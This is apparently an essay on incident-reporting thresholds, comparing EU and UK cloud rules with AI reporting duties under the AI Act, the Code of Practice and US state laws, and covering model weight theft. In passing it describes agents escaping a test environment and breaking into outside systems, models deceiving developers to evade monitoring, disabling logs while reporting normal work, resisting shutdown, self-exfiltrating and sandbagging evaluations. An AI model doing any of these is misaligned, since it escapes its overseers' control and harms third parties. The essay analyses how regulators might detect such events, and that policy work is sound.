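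Companies mainly feared having to send too many reports. Members of the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), an industry association, annotated the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2024) and estimated that the 10-minute limit would produce about 500 reports a year from each company. They said this was partly because the draft did not make clear whether a "cloud service" was a whole product or each of the many small programs inside it. They did not show how they calculated this figure, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it. Orgalim, another industry association, warned of "reporting fatigue", while Bitkom, which represents German digital companies, asked for a focus on actual impact.

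The German industry federation BDI criticised the €100,000 limit in its position paper, *Draft Implementing Regulation for the Application of Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, because such a loss might be severe for a smaller company but most likely not for a large multinational. It suggested leaving financial losses for the final report, because most companies can't calculate them within 24 hours.

DIGITALEUROPE thought an incident should have to meet at least two of the draft's criteria before it became reportable. It wanted to delete the criteria for death and injury, arguing that a provider could not know about them. It also questioned the criterion for trade secrets, because NIS2 requires a significant impact on the service, and an employee who passes secrets to a competitor may not affect the service at all. Finally, it objected that any unauthorised access would be reportable, even if the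 intruder reached nothing important.

The Commission accepted several of these points:

- The financial threshold rose from €100,000 to €500,000.
- The limit for a complete cloud outage rose from 10 to 30 minutes.
- The test for reputational damage disappeared.
- Malicious access became reportable only if it could cause severe operational disruption.
- Recurring incidents had to meet the financial-loss test together.

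The Commission adopted the €500,000 and 30-minute thresholds that ECSO's members had proposed. For partial outages, they asked for four hours, but the Commission kept the threshold at one. It also kept the phrase "capable of causing" and the tests for trade secrets, death and injury. DIGITALEUROPE had suggested a minimum of 100,000 users for data compromised by a suspected attacker, but the Commission did not add a minimum.

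Companies that have to file the reports have an interest in filing fewer, and some of their comparisons favoured their case. DIGITALEUROPE called 10 minutes very short compared with the old limit of 5,000,000 user-hours, but 10 minutes would have been more lenient for a service with more than 30 million affected users. BDI made a better point about large multinationals, which the higher figure doesn't resolve, because a fixed sum that is serious for a company with a turnover of €10 million is still trivial for one a thousand times larger.

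The 2024 tests are exhaustive at EU level, but NIS2 lets member states adopt stricter rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026), published in January, would amend NIS2. According to the law firm Freshfields, the proposal would stop member states from imposing additional obligations on companies that Regulation 2024/2690 covers.

### How the United Kingdom changed the thresholds

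When the UK left the EU, it kept the 2018 regulation, whose thresholds were designed for a market of 28 countries. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) called the thresholds "not fit for purpose" and reported that the authorities were receiving very few notifications. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *UK incident reporting laws updated as ransomware attacks rise* quotes the government's explanation that the thresholds were "generally too high to trigger reporting in the United Kingdom". A service with 300,000 British users and none elsewhere would have had to be down for almost 17 hours to reach the outage threshold.

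The government decided to take the thresholds out of legislation and let the ICO set them in guidance, as other UK authorities already did for essential services. Of the 38 respondents who answered its question on this, 45% agreed and 27% disagreed. The most common objection was that the ICO could change the thresholds without consulting anyone. Six respondents worried about diverging from the EU, a risk the government considered necessary.

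In September 2021 the ICO consulted on two options. One kept the EU's tests but lowered the thresholds. The other dropped fixed thresholds and had providers rate an incident as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) for its effect on the service's functions, its effect on information and the difficulty of recovery. Providers would have to report an incident that scored three. In the ICO's worked examples the score is the highest of the three ratings, so a single "high" would be enough. The ICO suggested "high" for an incident that affected at least 10% of users for an hour or more.

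The second option would have adapted to providers of different sizes. The ICO recognised that fixed numbers do not, but chose the first option anyway. Since 12 January 2022, the UK thresholds have been 750,000 user-hours of unavailability, 15,000 users for a loss of integrity, authenticity or confidentiality, and £850,000 of damage to one user. The test for risks to public safety, public security or life stayed the same. Article 4, which contained the old thresholds, is now blank in the UK's copy of the European Commission's regulation.

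The two user-based figures are 15% of the EU originals. The damage threshold is roughly €1,000,000 converted into pounds, which makes sense because the size of the market doesn't affect how badly one customer suffers. The service with 300,000 users now has to report an outage of more than 2.5 hours.

This arrangement is attractive for AI because a regulator can quickly correct a badly set threshold. Nobody has much experience of how often frontier developers have serious incidents, so the first thresholds in any law are likely to be wrong. The drawback is that companies are less certain what next year's rule will be. A duty to consult before each change would reduce that problem while keeping the flexibility.

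The UK is preparing to change its rules again through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations to report incidents that have had, or are likely to have, a significant impact in the UK. Only data centres would also have to report some near misses. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan argued that the existing test misses attackers who steal data without disrupting a service, as well as those who hide in a network and wait. For cloud providers, the ICO's guidance already closes part of the first gap, because it covers a loss of confidentiality that affects enough users.

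"Likely" is narrower than the EU's "capable of causing", but UK industry also worried about over-reporting. The trade association techUK argued that any phishing email is technically "capable of" a significant impact if the organisation lacks adequate defences. Narayan replied that unsuccessful phishing emails would clearly not be reportable. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, a membership body for cybersecurity professionals, was more concerned about the lack of numerical thresholds, since companies without clear thresholds may report too much to be safe.

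The government plans to consult on thresholds for each sector and then set them in secondary legislation, so the numbers it moved into guidance in 2022 would return to law. The bill has not yet passed, and the House of Lords is due to consider the latest amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

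## How AI laws define a reportable incident

The cloud regulation measures incidents in users, minutes and euros. AI laws mostly describe the harm in words, and the few numerical thresholds they contain are very high.

### The AI Act's four harms

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out the definition from Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction is serious if an AI system is involved and one of four harms results, even indirectly:

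- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition applies to two groups of companies. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some recruitment and credit-scoring tools, to report to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that includes frontier developers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, and sometimes to national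 authorities.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as the lawyer Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed many of them to December 2027, according to Hennis (2026) in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a commentary from a training firm.

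The Commission's draft contains the most detailed official interpretation of the four harms, but it is not binding and covers only high-risk systems, expressly excluding general-purpose models. A frontier developer's lawyers will probably still consult it, because the reporting duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models use the same definition. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that companies could comment on the draft until 7 November 2025 and that a final version should apply from August 2026.

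Under the draft's interpretation, serious harm to health includes an illness or injury that puts someone in hospital, and a psychological illness that stops someone from carrying on with daily life. The infrastructure test is much harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible. The European Commission's examples are a substation that would take years to replace and a civil registry that nobody can reconstruct. A day-long city blackout caused by an agent might not meet this test if engineers could switch the power back on, although any deaths would make the incident reportable.

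The draft links this test to NIS2. A severe operational disruption that a company has reported under NIS2 is a serious incident under the AI Act only if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible.

Article 3(49) leaves out the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission would in effect put it back by counting only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action.

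All four tests require harm that has already occurred. This is an odd fit for general-purpose models, because the Act singles them out partly for harm they might cause. Its description of their systemic risks, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects such as major accidents.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU document from July 2025 that explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's section on the most capable models, covers serious incidents in Commitment 9. The commitment sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which Article 3(49) does not mention. This category covers cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself.

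The addition matters because a theft or break-in can be reportable before anyone is hurt. But its legal effect is uncertain, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. A developer could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four harms, and that the Code merely sets a deadline for such cases. The more natural reading is that companies that signed the Code promised to report serious breaches even if none of those harms follows, since the item would otherwise add very little. Developers that have not signed the Code have made no such promise.

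The Code also offers a more practical way to handle uncertainty, because a signatory must report without waiting for proof if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm or the breach. The Commission has published a form for these reports, based on Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

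### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
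- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the first three categories all require actual harm. They consider this an exceptionally high threshold for a basic report that takes little effort. A cloud provider has to report a loss of €500,000, less than a thousandth of the American $1 billion threshold.

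The table applies the three sets of rules to some invented events.

| Event | AI Act | Code of Practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user follows a chatbot's medical advice and dies | Reportable if the advice led to the death, even indirectly | Same | Probably not reportable: no loss of control, and far fewer than 50 deaths |
| A hiring tool built on the model rejects applicants of one ethnicity | Probably reportable as a breach of rights obligations | Same | Not reportable |
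| An agent ruins $20 million of equipment, injuring nobody | Probably reportable as harm to property | Same | Probably not reportable |
| An intruder copies the weights but has not used them | Not reportable under the four harms | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not reportable until somebody is injured or dies |
| A model conceals its actions from its developer during ordinary work, without harm | Not reportable | Not reportable by itself | Reportable if it meets every condition of the fourth category |

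The states go further than the EU only in the fourth category. It is the only part of their definition that could give an authority a warning before anyone is hurt, so it matters whether a developer can apply it.

### Systems, models and indirect causes

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry has criticised the EU definition because many of its terms are undefined or vague. The Act does not define "incident". In its draft, the European Commission suggests that the word means an unplanned deviation in performance, such as misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour.

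Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*, but frontier developers have to report on *models*. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes a system as a machine-based one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. A file of weights cannot do this until somebody puts software around it, so the model inside ChatGPT is a component of a system.

The distinction between a model and a system matters mainly when different companies make them. For example, a bank might build an assistant on another company's model, and the assistant might wrongly freeze thousands of accounts. The fault could lie in the model, in the bank's instructions to it or in the bank's database. The incident involves the bank's system, but the Act does not explain when it also becomes the model developer's incident. The Code avoids this problem by using a test of whether the "involvement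 of their model" led to the harm.

An agent in an internal test raises a similar question. The agent and its tools look like a system, but nobody has put it on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act covered the Hugging Face breach but may not cover similar incidents in future.

Causation is also difficult to establish, because the harm can be indirect. The European Commission's draft uses the usual legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. In one of its examples, software misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient gets the wrong treatment. Under the draft, the software still counts as a cause of the harm, even though the doctor chose the treatment.

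This works for a scanner, but the test is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot how much pesticide to use, gets an answer ten times too high and poisons a stream. The chatbot caused the harm if the farmer would otherwise have followed the label, but not if the farmer had also misread the label and would have oversprayed anyway. The developer has at most the conversation, and would also need to know whether the farmer had misread the label. The draft would also limit causation to a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which excludes little when a model is intended to help with almost anything.

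In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board, and OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the incident with each of the four harms and finds that none clearly applied, though damage to property was arguable. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission named a provision that required the report. Hennis suggests that the Code made filing easier because it states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

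One voluntary filing doesn't show that the definition works, because OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time. A developer whose agents' actions had gone unnoticed could have read the same four harms and filed no report.

### Deception and loss of control

The American definition avoids some of these problems but relies on two concepts that are hard to establish. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is notoriously difficult to define, particularly if the definition depends on an AI agent's "intentions".

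A coding agent might switch off a log, finish its task and report that everything went normally. It may have been avoiding the developer's monitoring, or it may have done so because the log was filling the disk, and not mentioned it because its reports leave out most things. To find out, engineers could read the full record of its work, or run the task a hundred times with plenty of disk space to see whether the agent still switches off the log. This takes time, and the answer may still be a matter of degree.

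The Code defines deception by its results, as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This avoids questions about a model's intent, but "systematically" suggests a pattern, and a developer may have seen the behaviour only once. In any case, the Code does not make deception a reason to report.

Loss of control is no easier to define. An agent has escaped control in some sense if it keeps running for ten seconds after a stop command, or if it works unnoticed for a week but stops as soon as it is told to. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking how much time and effort the developer needed to regain control. This would make the concept more precise, but the developer can answer only after the event is over.

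### Triggers that presuppose the answer

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a report is meant to produce information about an incident, so a law should not require a developer to have that information before reporting. To use the fourth category, a developer has to know that its model used deception, that the deception was aimed at its controls, that no evaluation was designed to elicit it, and that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that is unsure about any one of these conditions can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, and no outsider will have the evidence to disagree.

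The last condition is the hardest to apply, because experts disagree about whether an episode increases catastrophic risk even when they have all the facts. An authority that received reports from several developers would be better placed to judge than any one of them, since it could see whether the same thing was happening elsewhere.

The three categories that require harm have the opposite defect, because much of what a developer reports would already be in the news. A government would not need a report to know that 50 people had died, though it might need one to learn that an AI model was involved.

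Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Developers would also have to report model theft, even if it had not yet caused harm. More generally, Arnold and Llerena want developers to report information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or demonstrate a failure of safety or security. They accept that a broad trigger is reasonable only if the report is short, and would keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures.

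The diagnosis is convincing, but parts of the remedy have the same problem. A company cannot easily predict what will change a government's understanding, because it doesn't know what the government already knows. "Unexpected" is also awkward, because a developer that assumed its agents would try to escape could describe each attempt as expected, and so the most pessimistic company might send the fewest reports. The third candidate, a failure of safety or security, seems the most usable, because engineers can often see within hours that a safeguard has failed, even if they don't know why.

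### The case for a narrower duty

A wider trigger has drawbacks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) warns that a threshold can be so low that authorities receive more reports than they can use. The paper draws on nine American safety-critical industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

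Companies have exploited vague wording in reporting rules. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on possible defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

Precise wording has failed too. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report thefts in which the attacker had taken both the data and the key. The exemption was clear, but its drafters had not thought of that case. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Lawmakers who list AI incidents today are likely to overlook cases in the same way.

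The paper finds that few reporting systems both teach an industry about safety and hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine tend to report less. A longer list of incidents that must be reported also gives a company's lawyers more chances to argue that an ambiguous event falls outside it.

These are good arguments against a duty to report anything interesting, but they are weaker against a low threshold that is also specific. Cloud law already requires a provider to report any *suspected* malicious action that compromises a service's data, however few users it affects, and even if the provider does not know who the attacker was or what they wanted. An AI law could similarly require a developer to send a brief notice when a model reaches a network that the developer had closed to it, when monitoring stops without explanation, or when weights leave their secure storage. The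 developer could then investigate deception and catastrophic risk and put its findings in a later report.

Such a list would also be easier to enforce. An inspector can check the logs to see whether an agent reached a forbidden address, but could argue with the company for months about whether the agent was deceptive.

### Near misses

Each of these laws sets its reporting threshold somewhere in a sequence that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides into four stages. A *hazard* is a dangerous condition in a system. It becomes a *situation* when the system is in an environment where the condition matters. An event that follows is a *near miss* if it causes no harm and a *harm event* if it does.

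For an AI agent, the hazard might be a flaw in the software that isolates a test environment from the internet. The situation arises when a developer runs an agent there that is skilled enough at hacking to exploit the flaw. It is a near miss if the agent gets out but an engineer stops it before it reaches anyone's computer, and a harm event if the agent breaks into another company's systems.

NIS2 and the Code of Practice both use the term "near miss", but they apply it at different stages. Under NIS2, an intruder waiting inside a network is already an incident, and it must be reported if it could cause severe disruption. Under the Code, a near miss is when a *serious incident* could have happened but did not. The AI Act does not use the term. If only the Act's four harms counted, the same intruder would be at most a near miss. The Act's definition therefore leaves out many events that a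 cloud provider would have to report within a day.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1. At that rate, ten harmful incidents a year would come with up to 3,000 near misses, which would give analysts plenty to study but would be very hard for a small office to process. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it could be quite different.

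In the nine industries, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. The voluntary American aviation system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, but a railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

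NIS2 also relies on voluntary reports of near misses. Because it covers thousands of companies, authorities can learn something even if most never take part. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if even one doesn't report, authorities could miss a large share of the evidence.

Some developers have accepted in principle that information about events that caused no harm is worth sharing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities of concern. None of these categories requires actual harm. But the information goes to competitors rather than authorities, and the institute found it unclear how the agreement works in detail.

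According to Hennis, signatories to the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require a company to reassess its safety framework. Under the Code, reports of serious incidents should also include data on related near misses. A near miss that never leads to anything worse does not need its own report.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face breach below the state's reporting threshold.

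This evidence supports a wider duty, but not necessarily a duty to report near misses. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents broke into another company's systems, so it was not a near miss in the ordinary sense. California's definition excluded the breach because it did not cover that kind of harm. Lawmakers could fix this by adding serious unauthorised access to the list of harms, without requiring reports of near misses.

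A general duty would also have to define "could have". A developer may have thousands of agents running at once, and agents often try an action, find that they lack permission and try something else. A broad definition might count each refusal as a near miss. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a more cautious proposal, in which reporting would be mandatory for high-consequence events, including deaths and threats involving chemical or biological materials, and voluntary for near misses.

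As a compromise, laws could require individual reports of a few near misses, such as an agent's escape from a closed environment or an attempt to steal model weights that got past several defences, and let developers report routine ones in periodic totals. Arnold and Llerena consider periodic reporting increasingly attractive as attention moves to models that are not yet public. They also suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports. AI laws could also adopt the cloud regulation's rule on recurring incidents, so that small failures with the same apparent cause could together require a report.

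### What to count instead of users, minutes and euros

Cloud thresholds can be precise because a provider knows roughly how many customers it has, when the service stopped and what the repairs cost. A numerical threshold for models would need a quantity that rises with the danger and that a developer can estimate quickly. Several quantities are possible, but each would miss something important.

| Quantity | What it would catch | What it would miss |
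|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries or damage | Harm that has already happened | Stolen weights that nobody has used, and escapes without damage |
| Users affected | A faulty update that reaches millions of people | One user who gets serious help with a weapon |
| Outside systems entered without permission | Agents that attack other companies | Harm through conversation, and the difference between a hobby site and a hospital |
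| Time until the developer regains control | Agents that work unnoticed or evade shutdown | Damage done within a minute |
| The model's level of dangerous capability | Security failures with the most capable models | Harm from weaker models, and abilities that tests did not reveal |
| Number of safeguards that failed | Near misses in which one last barrier held | Failures at companies with few safeguards to begin with |

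A monetary threshold is the easiest to carry over from cloud law, but it works badly for some of the things that agents damage. In its draft, the European Commission suggests that harm to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious, though it puts more weight on whether the owner can still use the property. The threshold is €100 for a €2,000 computer and €5 million for a factory that cost €100 million. For a free wiki or an open-source program it is zero, so it can't help determine whether the harm is serious.

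The number of users has a different weakness as a measure of harm. In an outage, twice as many users means roughly twice the harm. But when a model can help someone make a weapon, almost all the danger may come from a single conversation, regardless of how many other people use the model.

A model's capability is probably the best guide to how much its theft or escape matters. Developers that signed the Code must already define tiers of systemic risk and the safeguards that each tier requires, so a law could refer to those tiers. But each company defines its own, and could do so in a way that means fewer incidents have to be reported. Test results are also imperfect evidence of what a model can do. The European Commission's glossary for the Code gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

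A law could avoid some of these gaps by combining two quantities. It might require a report whenever a top-tier model enters any outside system without permission, and set a minimum of perhaps ten systems for less capable models. Both numbers would be guesses at first, as 5,000,000 user-hours was, but the developer could check them against its logs on the first day.

Theft of weights and escapes from closed environments may not need a minimum. These events should be rare enough that an authority can read every report, and small ones may be as informative as large ones. That might change as agents become more common. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give a regulator narrow powers to revise the list, since some events will be less worth reporting once their causes are well understood.

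## Theft of model weights

Stealing a model's weights is much like stealing files from a cloud provider. In both cases, an attacker gets into a company's systems and copies confidential data. Cloud providers already have to report such thefts, so if their reporting duty suits any AI incident, it should suit this one.

### One theft under four sets of rules

Suppose an intruder copies all the weights of a model that a frontier developer has finished training but not released. The developer's chatbot keeps running, and the intruder touches no customer data. Two weeks later the security team finds traces of the copying, but can't tell who did it or whether the thief has used the model.

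Under the 2018 cloud thresholds, the theft clearly fails three of the four tests, because no user lost access, had their data's confidentiality breached or suffered a financial loss. The fourth test is whether the theft created a risk to public safety, public security or life, and the best evidence would be the developer's own evaluations. The theft probably created such a risk if the evaluations showed that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but probably not if the model was only a slightly better office assistant. With an unreleased model, the developer quite likely would not have finished its evaluations, and would then have had little evidence for judging the risk.

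The present cloud rules are more promising because they cover the exfiltration of trade secrets. The European Commission took its definition of a trade secret from a 2016 EU directive. Information qualifies if people in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights should meet all three conditions, but a developer with very poor security could argue that it had not taken reasonable steps, so it had no trade secret to lose and nothing to report under this test. That argument would suggest that the developer had also breached NIS2's requirement to secure its systems.

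The trade-secret test covers all of a company's trade secrets, whether or not they concern its cloud service. If a developer is a cloud provider because of its chatbot, the theft of a model with no users could count as a significant incident. DIGITALEUROPE's objection to the draft still applies, because such a theft has not affected the company's services. The Commission kept the test anyway, so it presumably considers the theft significant in itself, but a court might disagree.

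The theft would probably meet the financial test too, mainly because of the cost of responding to it. Ten forensic specialists at €2,000 a day cost €500,000 in 25 days, and legal fees would take the total over the limit. The model's value would hardly matter, because the developer still has the weights and does not need to replace them. Another test covers malicious compromise of data "related to the provision of a cloud computing service", which describes the weights behind the public chatbot better than those of an unreleased model.

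Developers that signed the Code of Practice would have to report the theft. The European Commission's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Signatories also promise to report incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, so the duty should apply even though this model is unreleased.

The Code requires a report when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, but in an ordinary theft the thief takes the model, and the model doesn't cause the breach. The rule probably still covers theft, because its reference to an unauthorised actor would serve little purpose if it covered only models that copy themselves out. A lawyer could make only a weak argument for that narrower reading. The required contents of the report also fit theft badly. The first report must describe the resulting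 harm and its victims, which the developer doesn't know yet, and the final one must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, even though an ordinary theft doesn't result from the model's outputs.

Developers that have not signed the Code have a stronger case for not reporting a theft. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act lists model theft and accidental leakage among the dangers that a provider's cybersecurity should address, and it covers the reporting of serious incidents in a separate sentence. Under the Act, these developers should therefore protect their weights, but they must report a theft only if it leads to one of the Act's four harms.

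In California, New York and Illinois the theft would not be reportable, because it has not led to a death or injury. California's lawmakers added this condition deliberately. A California Legislature bill analysis lists an amendment that reduced some categories "to those that actually result in harm", and the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* confirms that the condition on weight theft was added by amendment.

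SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", but they do not have to tell the state when those protections fail. Read literally, the law's 24-hour rule for imminent risks to life applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft does not become one until somebody has been hurt.

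The financial loss from the theft does not make it a catastrophe under SB 53, even though the law counts intangible property and a frontier model may be worth more than $1 billion. A catastrophic risk has to involve the model doing something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control, and a human thief copying a file does not meet that condition.

### Where the comparison with a data breach ends

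Neither a cloud provider nor an AI developer can get stolen data back, but the cloud provider's customers can make their data less useful to the thief by changing their passwords and cancelling their cards. No comparable step works for model weights. If the developer withdraws the model from sale, the thief's copy still runs as well as before. The developer's monitoring and filters don't cover that copy, because they work only on the developer's own service.

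The harm from a theft is likely to come later and through other people. A thief might sell the model, or use it quietly for a year. If somebody then uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital will notice the attack but may not know which model was involved. This makes California's condition particularly awkward, because the duty to report the theft might arise long after it happened, and only if somebody traced the injury back to the stolen weights.

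A developer's customers notice nothing when its model weights are stolen. A cloud provider would find it hard to hide an outage, because customers complain within minutes. But outsiders may never find out about a weight theft if the developer's monitoring misses it or the company decides to keep quiet. That makes a legal duty to notify more important for weight theft than for outages, but also harder to enforce.

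User counts are almost useless for judging how serious a theft is. A three-year-old model with 100 million users may be no better than one anyone can download for free, so a stolen copy would add little to what criminals can already do. An unreleased model has no users but may be far ahead of anything public. The gap between the stolen model and the best public one seems a better guide. That gap shrinks as public models improve, so an authority that hears about the theft a year later may have missed the most dangerous period.

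### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. *The New York Times* made this public in July 2024, while it was suing OpenAI over copyright. Its report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so by their account no weights were stolen.

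OpenAI's executives told employees about the incident at a meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. Nor did they see a risk to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no links to any foreign state.

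The point about customers follows the same logic as the cloud thresholds of the time, which measured most harm through users. Under those thresholds, the intrusion would probably not have been reportable even if OpenAI had been a covered cloud provider. It probably would be reportable under the present trade-secret test, which applies regardless of whose data the attacker took.

The executives may have been right that the hacker was a private individual without foreign ties, but that was a poor reason not to tell the FBI. A private individual can sell secrets to a government, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies are much better placed than an AI company to judge whether someone has foreign ties. The trade-secret test also applies regardless of who the attacker is, so a company can't rely on its own guess about the attacker's identity.

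Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, but a spokesperson said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to it.

Since the Hugging Face breach, it is harder to see the theft of model weights as mainly a commercial problem than it was in 2024. That year Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the *Times* that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if somebody else owned her company's latest technology, and called the longer-term danger "really speculative". As Arnold and Llerena describe the breach, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, exploited a previously unknown software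 flaw to get out of their test environment. Anyone who had stolen that model could have used the same skill against targets of their choice.

### Attempts, partial copies and insiders

Real incidents are often less clear-cut than an outsider taking a complete copy of the weights. The table shows how the rules might apply to some variations, assuming that nobody has been hurt and that NIS2 covers the developer.

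| Event | NIS2 trade-secret test | Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer blocks an attack before anyone gets in | Not reportable: a near miss | Not reportable by itself | Not reportable |
| The developer removes an intruder who was close to the weights | Probably reportable | Unclear | Not reportable |
| An intruder copies part of the weights | Probably reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
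| An employee takes a copy to a competitor | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| A competitor trains its own model on the developer's outputs | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |

The words "capable of causing" bring some failed thefts under NIS2. A developer may have to report an intruder who got into its network, even if it stopped them from copying the weights. This is sensible, because the same person may try again elsewhere. The Code's definition includes access, so it would cover an intruder who opened the weights without copying them. An intruder who never reached the weights might still have committed a serious cyberattack, but the Code sets no threshold for how serious an attack must be.

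Partial copies are difficult because the danger is not proportional to the amount stolen. Half a model's weights may be useless alone but valuable if the thief later takes the rest. The developer may also be unsure what it has lost. A model with 500 billion weights stored at two bytes each occupies one terabyte. If the logs show 600 gigabytes leaving the network, the thief might have 60% of the model or all of a smaller version. Cloud providers that can't count their affected users must assume the highest possible number. A developer could similarly assume that the thief has a complete copy until it knows otherwise.

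The word "unauthorised" is harder to apply to insiders. An engineer may have permission to use the weights every day but not to take them home. The Code's definition of exfiltration probably covers an engineer who takes them anyway, though it would be clearer if it referred to unauthorised copying. The Code's glossary also counts accidental leaks and a model's own escape as insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but that definition describes what signatories must guard against. The exfiltration definition requires an unauthorised actor, so it may not cover an engineer who accidentally puts the weights on a public server if nobody has downloaded them yet.

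Suppliers complicate this further. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how outsiders used information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, to help them access a restricted Anthropic model. Thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, which also handles data for AI developers. Using a restricted model is less serious than having its weights, because the developer can cut off access. But the breach happened at Mercor, which is not a frontier developer, and the state AI laws do not require such companies to report anything.

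### Copying a model through its interface

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without access to the weights, by asking the stronger model many questions.

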